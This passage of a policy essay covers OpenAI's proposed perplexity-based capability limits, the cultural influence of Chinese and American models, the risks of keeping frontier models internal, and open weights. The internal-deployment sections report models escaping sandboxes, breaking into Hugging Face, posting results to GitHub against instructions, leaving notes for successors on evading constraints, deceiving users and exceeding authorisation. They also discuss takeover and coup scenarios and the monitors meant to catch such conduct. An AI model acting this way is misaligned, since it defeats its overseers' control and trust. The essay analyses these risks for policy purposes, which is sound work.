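|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | Below 0.80 | Above 45% |
| Solutions to open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Further major abilities expected | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Perplexity is attractive as an early limit because a developer can measure it before knowing everything a model can do. Pachocki wanted an agreement soon because he thought AI could fundamentally improve AI training methods as early as 2027, according to cash.ch's *OpenAI-Chefwissenschaftler schlägt gemeinsame Grenzen für KI vor*.

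But perplexity misses many gains in capability. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledged that reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, and proposed using other measurements as well.

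Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable, as Microsoft's AI chief objected in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI tested its models on its own private code, so outsiders can't check the results. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. A neutral body could reduce these problems by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring the score per character. Even then, a model trained mostly on computer code would do better on a test made of code, whether or not it was more dangerous.

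OpenAI has published its own scores, even though they show competitors how far it has got. Askell and colleagues recommend this kind of first step, and rivals could respond by publishing theirs. In a very close race, though, seeing the scores could lead a company that is slightly behind to hurry. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* noted that other laboratories' figures weren't available.

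The rest of the plan is unfinished. Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date. His one example of a milestone that would let developers go further was a successor to the tools that now monitor a model's written reasoning. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the proposal didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The first reports didn't mention any other developer that had agreed to it.

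A ceiling on capability is also harder to agree on than a minimum standard of safety. Companies that adopt the same safety tests can still compete to build the best model, but a ceiling limits how capable their models can be. Competition authorities might object to a private agreement between rivals to set one, and a developer outside the agreement could overtake them all. Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. If governments gave that body the power to inspect models and penalise companies, it could back a common limit as the nuclear regulator backs that industry's inspectors.

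## What cultural influence does a widely used model have?

When a developer holds a model back, alone or by agreement with its rivals, people may turn to a competitor's model instead. The competitor may then gain influence as well as revenue, because many people now write, study and look things up with AI models. A popular argument against restraint is that if American companies withhold their models, the rest of the world will come to rely on Chinese ones and absorb Chinese values from them.

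A developer shapes a model by choosing its training text, which may contain far more English than Swahili, and then deciding which kinds of answer to reward. As a result, the model tends to give certain examples, use certain phrases and leave certain facts out. Newspapers have such tendencies too, but their readers know which paper they are reading. People may read a model's sentences in a colleague's email, a school worksheet or a reply from their bank, and they usually can't tell which model produced them.

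When many people use the same model, its leanings can shift public opinion. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30 per cent of a country's adults write about a tax proposal with the same assistant, and that this moves 5 per cent of them from opposing the tax to supporting it. National support rises by 1.5 percentage points. If half of these users had used an assistant that leaned equally far the other way, the two shifts would have cancelled out. A model's influence therefore depends on how strongly it leans, how much people absorb from it, and how many others use models with the same leaning.

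### Do models from different countries lean differently?

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked a range of popular models to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They found that the moral judgements in these descriptions differed between models from different parts of the world. A journal published the work in January 2026.

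Models from the same country also differed. American models differed significantly from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models fell into two groups, one focused on users abroad and the other on users at home. The same model's judgements also changed with the language of the prompt, so someone who tests a model only in English may miss how it responds in Arabic.

Developers may not have intended these differences. A model might describe a Chinese leader favourably because most of its Chinese training text does. But Chinese developers have a direct reason to shape their models' political answers, since Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

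CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Its parent agency, NIST, published the finding in September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The ratio alone is hard to interpret, because it could mean 4 per cent against 1 per cent or 80 per cent against 20.

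CAISI's later test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, is more informative. CAISI asked the model questions in four languages. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. The model was minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic, but in Chinese it was about as censored as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

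On these figures, people who write in Chinese encounter most of the censorship, and many of them already live with similar censorship in newspapers and search engines. Users in Mexico or Egypt encounter very little. However, agreement with talking points is only one form of influence. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported that the China Media Project, a research group in the United States, called DeepSeek a "much more sophisticated propaganda tool than we all thought". The group thought DeepSeek aimed to offer "guidance" that serves China's strategic interests. A model could do that without repeating slogans, by mentioning some facts before others.

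CAISI also had a political assignment under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which was to examine Chinese models for Chinese Communist Party talking points. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". The benchmark is built around Chinese talking points, so it can't show whether American models repeat American talking points.

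Less information is available about newer Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship. CAISI and its British counterpart focused on hacking when they assessed Kimi K3 in July (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The scores for K2 Thinking may be a poor guide to its much larger successor.

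### What happens to people who write with a model?

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to argue one side. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts, and the writers completed a survey about their own attitudes. The assistant affected both the opinions in people's posts and their answers to the survey.

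The survey result is the more important of the two. A tired writer might accept a suggestion she disagrees with just to finish the task, but in the survey, participants gave their own opinions.

The experiment is less informative about ordinary commercial models, because the researchers deliberately made the assistant one-sided, while most companies try to avoid that on contested questions. Participants also took the survey soon after writing, so the result doesn't show whether the shift lasted. Researchers can also detect quite small effects with a sample this large. With 500 people in each of two groups, they have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.18 standard deviations, which for the height of adult men would be a little over a centimetre.

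Style may spread more easily than opinion because people are less likely to notice it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 118 people from India and the United States completed writing tasks related to their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western styles, changing both how they wrote and what they wrote about. The paper illustrates the concern with a person who is asked to name a favourite celebrity and ends up naming Sylvester Stallone.

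The Indian participants also gained less efficiency from the suggestions than the Americans did, perhaps because they had more to correct. A Western model can therefore change how people elsewhere write even if it is less useful to them and nobody gave it a political purpose.

The study had only 118 participants and needs repeating on a larger scale. It also doesn't show whether Indian writers would keep the Western style after switching the suggestions off. If they wouldn't, the model has changed some documents but probably not the writers' habits.

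### Signs of change in society at large

Outside experiments, the clearest evidence of influence is in vocabulary. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and compared each word's frequency with what earlier years would have predicted. Words that language models favour, such as "delves", had become much more common than expected, and the researchers estimated that authors had used a model on at least 13.5 per cent of abstracts from 2024.

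This shows that scientists publish text from models, but not that they have changed how they speak or think. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) found that words typical of ChatGPT became more common in academic talks on YouTube after its release. That is better evidence of a change in people's own language, although some speakers may have read from a script that a model helped write.

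Changes in opinion are much harder to detect. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it would probably miss the 1.5-point shift in the tax example. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that shift, a pollster would need to question about 17,000 people before the assistant spread and another 17,000 afterwards. Even then, an election campaign or a recession might explain the change. Researchers could learn more when a company launches a model in one country months before launching it in a similar neighbouring country, because they could compare how opinion changed in each.

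### Would the world be left with Chinese models?

Cyril Gorlla, who runs the San Francisco AI company CTGT, told Albergotti that American officials fear heavy use of Chinese models could gradually shift society towards Beijing's worldview. Advocates of wide release argue that if American companies offer only hosted access, developers in countries such as Brazil or Indonesia who want weights will build on Chinese ones, and Chinese values will spread through their products.

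*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

Most of the Chinese total comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March. All other Chinese models together had about 208 million, far fewer than the American total. Qwen's lead then grew. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads between January and mid-August 2026, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. CCPIT is a Chinese trade promotion body, but Fortune (2026) gives the same figures for Google and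 Meta. Alibaba's own figure of 3 billion also includes downloads from earlier years and other websites.

China's share of model downloads depends on which models one counts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) compiled the history of Hugging Face downloads. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reported that paper's download shares for popular new models, along with the result of a Stanford analysis that counted all downloads.

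| Downloads counted | Source | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, August 2024 to August 2025 | Stanford, in The Decoder | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Popular new models, up to August 2025 | Longpre and colleagues | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| About 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | Lambert and Brand | 56% | 35% |

Both national shares are low in the Stanford analysis, probably because many downloads are of versions that volunteers have compressed or adapted. According to Hugging Face (2026), independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17 per cent before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. More recently, Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report from Chinese state media, cited Hugging Face data in which Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads over the past year. China leads in all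 these counts, but the size of its lead varies.

### How much influence does a download carry?

Lambert and Brand count every web request for a model's files as a download. An automated system that fetches a small model every night would add 365 downloads a year, even if nobody read its output, while a bank that downloads a model once and makes it available to 50,000 employees would add one. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these problems but found that the available data on actual use showed the same trends.

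Their figures also show that models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, NVIDIA, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out, but CAISI found that its first-month downloads were less than 5 per cent of those of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* likewise describes adoption of the newer Chinese developers' models as quite limited.

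Alibaba leads mainly because it offers many small models that are cheap to run, which weakens the case for publishing frontier weights to gain influence. An American company could compete with those small models while keeping its best model private. There seems to be demand for such models. Lambert and Brand compared large models' downloads with a target based on their size and time since release. The larger gpt-oss and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super reached about 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs.

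Counting the text that models process is closer to measuring influence. OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many companies' models, publishes such figures. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* that Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion tokens in one week of August 2026 and American models processed 9.17 trillion. The American figure had more than doubled since the previous week, so the ratio is unstable. OpenRouter also doesn't count people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, and much of its traffic may be code, which is unlikely to affect anyone's political views.

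To study ordinary users, two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, counted visits from 135 countries to the websites of seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot services. Web traffic misses organisations that download a model and run it themselves (Conversable Economist, 2026). A fair comparison of national influence would need data on both web traffic and downloads, as well as an estimate of how many people read what each model writes.

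### Can people remove a model's leanings?

Developers who build on an open-weight model can change its political answers, so a Chinese model may lose its Chinese leanings before it reaches the public. CTGT tested this by distilling a new model from DeepSeek V4 Flash and comparing the two on 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one question related to China and a similar one that wasn't. AI models from four American companies judged the answers.

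DeepSeek's model either refused the sensitive questions or gave answers favourable to China, but the new model didn't inherit this behaviour. When researchers asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, a DeepSeek model replied that there was no evidence they existed, while the new model replied that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

CTGT tested only one pair of models and didn't establish why the censorship failed to carry over. It designed the new model for financial work, so if few training examples touched on politics, there may have been little censorship to copy. CTGT also sells distilled models, though none based on Chinese ones. The result shows that a distilled model doesn't always inherit censorship, but not how often it does.

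Some countries already adapt Chinese models to their own needs. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Rakuten launched Japan's largest model in March 2026 with some government funding, and the model's configuration files showed it was based on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is based on Qwen. These countries can train such models further on their own languages and customs more freely than they could train Claude or ChatGPT.

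Retraining can only correct leanings that a team knows about. The team can easily test answers about Tiananmen Square, but may never think to check how a model describes property rights or family life. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Nathan Lambert says that many companies can't use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models come from China. Since the training data are secret, these companies can't rule out an "indirect influence of Chinese values on Western business systems". An Indian company might reasonably have the same worry about American models whose training data are secret.

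China may also gain diplomatic influence without changing anyone's opinions. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai. Homeland Security News Wire warns that an institution that can distribute Chinese models could also ration them. China's leverage would come from control over future models and technical support, not from weights already downloaded, so it would be greatest over countries that need regular upgrades.

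### One popular chatbot or many open models?

Replacing Chinese models with a single popular American one might make people's writing more alike. A simple measure of this is the probability that two randomly chosen people use the same model, which is the sum of the squares of each model's share of users. If one hosted model has 80 per cent of users and another has 20 per cent, the probability is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68 per cent. With ten equally popular models, it is 10 per cent.

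Open weights make this variety possible but don't guarantee it. Lambert and Brand found that 69 per cent of new derivatives, or adapted versions of existing models, were based on Qwen in February 2026. At that rate, two randomly chosen new derivatives would both come from Qwen about 48 per cent of the time. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, many of which may be close copies. A version compressed to fit on a laptop will probably keep most of Qwen's habits, while one with extensive extra training on Tamil newspapers may lose many of them.

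A hosted model can give different users different answers. Buyl and colleagues found that a model's judgements can vary with the language of the prompt, and users can ask for a different style. But the developer controls the defaults, which most people probably never change, and can alter them for every user in a single update. This makes a bias easier to correct than in thousands of downloaded copies, but it also gives the developer, or a government with power over it, an easy way to introduce one.

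### What influence adds to a release decision

Cultural influence, like marginal risk, should be measured against what people would use otherwise. When Anthropic limits Mythos 5.2 to vetted users, the public can still use Fable 5.2, the filtered version. Its refusal to write exploits is unlikely to make people in other countries absorb fewer American values. National influence is therefore a weak argument against limiting dangerous functions to vetted users, though foreign security teams may resent being left out.

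Withholding a model entirely for a few weeks probably has little cultural effect, because people can keep using its predecessor. If American companies stopped releasing new models for years while Chinese companies continued, users would have a much stronger reason to switch. General hosted access would prevent most of the resulting loss of influence without publishing any weights. A developer that wants influence in India might achieve more by improving its model's suggestions for Indian writers, who gained less from AI help than Americans did in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

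Influence is a better argument for publishing some weights, because governments and companies that want a national model can't build one on a service they don't control. But they don't necessarily need the newest model. Rakuten built a model on DeepSeek V3 and launched it when V3 was about 15 months old. An American developer could meet some of this demand with small models, or with older ones whose abilities are already widely available. This would add much less risk than publishing its best model.

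China's present lead may not last either. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) is unsure whether Chinese companies' business models for open weights will work in the long run. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, many developers would need a new base model, and an American company could offer one.

A long experiment would give a much better idea of how much AI models influence culture. Researchers could randomly assign people in several countries to an American model, a Chinese model, a locally retrained one or no assistant for six months, and then compare their opinions and what they write without help. The group with no assistant would show how much changes anyway. If the American and Chinese groups hardly differed, national influence would be a poor reason to accept extra risk from a release. If only the local model preserved people's own styles, there would be a stronger case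 for giving other countries weights to adapt, whichever country the weights came from.

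## What are the risks of keeping the best models inside the company?

A company that withholds a model from the public usually keeps using it internally. Its staff can write code and run experiments with the model while managers decide whether to release it. Withholding the model prevents customers from misusing it, but employees still could, and the model might still do something harmful that nobody asked for.

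Companies also start using models internally before outsiders know the models exist. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026. It announced the model six weeks later and released a comparable public model, Fable 5, nine weeks after that. Anthropic's staff therefore had a model this capable about 15 weeks before the public did. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and the best model available to the public. Outsiders can rarely measure it, because the company decides when to reveal that a model exists.

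Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, describes three ways in which internal deployment can differ from a public service in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025). The internal system may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions. A few employees, or other AI systems, have privileged access to it. And the company can apply it to its most valuable work, especially AI research. Staff who test models, for example, often use "helpful-only" versions without the public model's safeguards, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. A malicious employee could use such a version to do things that no paying customer can.

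### Why a check before release may come too late

The AI Futures essay is mainly about future models that can do AI research on their own. It describes a cycle:

1. A company starts using a new model for AI research, while the public can't use it.
2. The model helps to build a more capable successor and influences what goals the successor ends up with.
3. The company releases the successor. If its goals conflict with people's and it is capable enough to take control from them, it does so.
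4. Otherwise, the company puts the successor to work on AI research, and the cycle begins again.

The essay's author thinks step 2 is a more important moment for a safety test than just before the public release in step 3, even though the catastrophe happens after that release. If a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, does most of the research, it can pass those goals on to the models it helps build. In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, when a release test would be years too late. The story is fictional, so it illustrates the order of events but not how likely they are.

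A company could in theory refuse to release a dangerous successor for as long as necessary, but the author doubts that this would work with a model far more capable than people. Such a model might appear safe in every test, or outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back. Competitors and customers would press for its release because it was so useful. It might also escape, or somebody might steal its weights and run them elsewhere.

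Delaying a release also gives officials and voters less time to understand what AI can do, and it leaves outside safety researchers studying weaker models. The author guesses that releasing a model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, does little to solve these problems.

The same delay also puts the public further behind as research speeds up. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the length of the tasks a company's best model can complete doubles every four months, and that the public gets each model four months late. The internal model can then complete tasks twice as long as the public one can. If AI-assisted research cuts the doubling time to one month, then with the same four-month delay the internal model can complete tasks 16 times as long.

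How much this matters today depends on how much of the research AI already does. Transformer reports that Claude was writing over 80 per cent of Anthropic's code by June 2026, and that OpenAI had increased the share of computing power it used for writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. Writing code is only part of research, and a person who chooses the experiments and checks the results can still catch many problems. But a model could sabotage research by altering a few numbers or steering researchers towards a dead end, which would be hard to spot because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

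There is much less evidence that a model's goals would carry over to its successors. According to Transformer, Reuters reported that an internal OpenAI model had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. The notes suggest one way a model might try to influence its successors, but they don't show that any later model adopted those aims.

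### Power from exclusive access

A large gap between a company's internal models and its public ones could be dangerous even if every model did exactly what its users wanted. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this risk in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought. People trying to seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or expose the plan. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this obstacle. A few executives or officials with sole access to such systems might also be able to plan, hack and persuade far better than anyone trying to stop them.

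Davidson and colleagues also warn about secret loyalties. Someone who controlled training could make a model secretly serve one person while behaving normally in tests. If the company used that model to build the next one, the loyalty could spread. Outside researchers would have little chance of noticing while the model stayed inside the company.

Stix and colleagues raise a similar worry based on commercial incentives. AI researchers are among an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a company that automates their work can pull ahead of its rivals and then use its better models to extend its lead. It may also sell less of its best technology, since a public model helps competitors, and it might never release some models at all. Stix and colleagues fear that a company could accumulate enough power in this way to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed.

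General access would reduce this risk, though it wouldn't give everyone equal power. Customers get a model with filters, but some employees can use one without them. The company also controls far more computers than its customers do, so it might run 100,000 copies of a model at once while a newspaper investigating it could afford only ten.

Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent institutions. A release limited to legislatures, courts, auditors and competing companies might provide much of this check on power without a public launch. AI Futures' low opinion of limited releases therefore seems more convincing when the aim is public understanding than when it is to check power.

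### The case for holding a model back anyway

Far more people outside a company than inside it might want to misuse its model. If one person in a million would attempt a serious attack with it, a service with 100 million users would have about 100 such people, while a company with 5,000 employees would have roughly a one in 200 chance of employing even one. The company also knows who its employees are and can monitor what they do. An insider with an unfiltered model could do more damage than an ordinary customer, but that is a reason for strict internal controls rather than wider release.

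The essay accepts that delaying public access probably reduces misuse in the short term, but says the effect over the following one to five years is unclear. It also acknowledges that the best way to prevent catastrophic misuse might be to deliberately keep a large gap between internal and public models, so that defenders always have much better models than attackers. This would require a company to give up a lot of revenue for years. It could also fail badly if the public model later improved in one large jump, because society would have had less practice with the steps in between.

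Holding a model back also keeps the leading company ahead, because rivals can't use the model in their own research. This is a strong argument for secrecy if the company plans to use its lead to slow down. But if it spends the extra months using its best model to build the next one even faster, the lead grows and nobody gets extra time for safety.

Internal use can reveal faults that tests miss, before millions of people have the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks led to new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design better tests. However, an AI company's staff don't use a model as a hospital or a school would. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company's findings from internal use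 may not apply elsewhere and that its monitors may miss some misbehaviour. The essay's author would prefer companies to try a model first in settings with lower stakes than their own AI research.

Delaying release might also be a first step towards delaying development. A company that is used to holding back launches may find it easier to hold back a training run, and the public may come to expect it to. The author considers this very possible and asks people who are relying on this possibility to say so openly. The author thinks the US export controls on Fable in June may have had some of this effect by delaying internal use as well as public access, though they didn't delay development.

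These arguments support holding a model back when it would give outsiders dangerous new abilities but does little independent research. As models take over more of the research, delaying only the public release becomes harder to defend. Mythos Preview was probably closer to the first case. The author, however, tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released it soon after training, because it didn't pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. But cyberattacks can do serious damage without causing a global catastrophe, and the delay gave defenders time to repair some flaws.

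### What happened inside OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. A day earlier it had described an incident involving its long-task model. According to Transformer, that model had been told to keep its test results private but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved the safeguards and gave it back to staff. The public learned of the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

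Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. The company had also stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any task where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It was letting these tasks resume only after assessing each one. OpenAI said the stricter standards had caused significant costs and delays. So a company can pause internal use when it has a strong enough reason. But these pauses followed a break-in and signs of a new level of cyber capability, so they don't show that delaying a release leads a company to delay research.

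At the end of September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Citing the Wall Street Journal, Rai adds that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also improved in a related way, as it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. A persistent model is more useful, but it may also keep going when it ought to stop and ask.

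Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company too, but applies "an extremely high bar" when it ships a model to users. That implies a lower bar for internal use, which makes sense for the risk of misuse, since employees are easier to vet than the public. It makes less sense for the risk that a model exceeds its instructions, because inside OpenAI such a model could reach the company's own code and computers.

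OpenAI's November policy, *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review required before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on containment. The training environments have no live internet connection, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the policy. During internal deployment, staff can give the model access to more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its infrastructure, so OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. For external deployment, OpenAI adds protections against misuse and misalignment among a much larger group of users.

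The internal review may therefore be the most important of these for the AI Futures argument, because it comes just before the model gains access to AI research tools. But the company is still reviewing its own model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees them.

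An incident during training on 20 September shows that stopping a model can depend on people as well as technical controls. A model that was supposed to be offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI only stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August the company had said that it expected teams to pause such work if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. It has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. That would have saved little time in September if most of the delay came before anybody gave the order.

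### What Axios's sources said, and what the companies confirmed

Most of what outsiders know about the debate at Anthropic and OpenAI over ending public releases comes from Mills's *AI employees sound alarm* (2026), which Axios published on 24 November. Its unnamed sources, of whom there were at least two dozen, said considerably more than the companies did publicly.

| | Unnamed sources | On the record |
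|---|---|---|
| Strength of unreleased models | Far more powerful than anything either company has released | An unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems |
| Control | Difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests; some models hide their reasoning or give a false account of it | Anthropic says "the hardest safety work is still ahead" |
| Release | Many employees doubt that these models can be released safely | OpenAI says new safety requirements could slow its releases; Anthropic says it may hold back even at a cost |
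| Training | Some insiders want companies to stop training new models | Anthropic says it delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security |

The number of sources makes it likely that the debate is real, but it is weaker evidence that the models can't be controlled, because readers can't see the tests or tell how many of the sources took part in them. Employees with serious worries may also be more willing to speak to a reporter than those without. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra supports part of the account, since the company confirmed that one model had fallen short on honesty and staying within its limits. But that model "didn't quite meet the bar", which is a much less serious problem than being impossible to contain.

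Some of the people Mills spoke to suggest keeping the most capable models inside the companies and selling products built on them for science, mathematics and business. This would earn money and limit what customers could do. It would also keep the models working inside the companies, where they are most dangerous according to the AI Futures essay, and give their owners the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

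### Which remedies reach inside the company?

Pausing internal use is the most direct remedy, because it stops a questionable model from shaping its successor. OpenAI's framework already has a similar rule for dangerous abilities. It requires adequate safeguards before release for models at the "High" level, and during development for models at the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release them. OpenAI could extend the rule to bad behaviour, so that a model that failed its release review for acting without permission would also lose access to research systems.

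A complete pause also stops useful safety work, so OpenAI moved that work to secure environments first. Close monitoring lets research continue, but Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's expanded system adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. Monitoring protects the company only as long as the monitor can recognise what the model is doing.

Outside evaluators can check whether such controls work. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine its systems from inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can access source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). Apollo will send a team of six for four months. One of its tasks is to find out whether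 models have tried to work against their developers during internal use, which outsiders could hardly learn otherwise.

The terms fall short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must also involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

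According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms make it hard for OpenAI to hide a bad result completely, though readers may not see all the evidence for it.

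Reporting duties would cover companies that don't invite evaluators in. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that current rules start too late, because most duties begin when a company releases a model, while the least understood risks come earlier. California's SB 53, the main American law in force on this subject, requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months. But Transformer found that developers can file these reports privately, the law sets no minimum standard for them, and a single state adviser reviews them. The governor can't order any change in response. Mackenzie Arnold, who works on AI law, thought that even the Hugging Face break-in seemed to fall outside the law's definition of a reportable incident.

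A badly designed duty could widen the gap. The AI Futures essay points out that SB 53 also requires a public report before a frontier model's release, with risk assessments and details of outside testing. If the report takes months to write, the company can use the model internally in the meantime. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to keep models internal by applying the main duties once staff begin to use a model extensively. This may not always require a new law. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could in most cases cover more than public or commercial release. They propose that companies write a system card before internal deployment and share it with selected staff and government agencies, which would inform officials without revealing the details to rivals.

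When a model can nearly or fully automate AI research, the AI Futures author would prefer that the company release it to the public before using it for that research. This would keep the gap between internal and public models small and let society see what a model does before it helps to build the next one. It would also give the company a commercial reason to finish its safety work quickly, since its own researchers couldn't use the model for AI research until it was released.

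The rule has two serious weaknesses. It would give the public earlier access to models that are good at designing pathogens or cyberattacks, so it could work only with strong filters. It would also be hard to enforce, because engineers at these companies use AI all day and an inspector would have to decide which of their tasks counted as AI research. However, the rule would have had a sensible result for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI judged that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorisation, so the company's researchers would have had to do without it as well.

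## Should the weights of frontier models be published?

OpenAI could withdraw its long-task model because nobody else had the weights. A developer that publishes weights can't do this, and users can keep running their copies whatever the developer or its government later decides. People have argued about this trade-off for years, and in July 2026 much of the American technology industry clashed over it with officials who were considering a ban on Chinese models.

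### What has changed since 2023?

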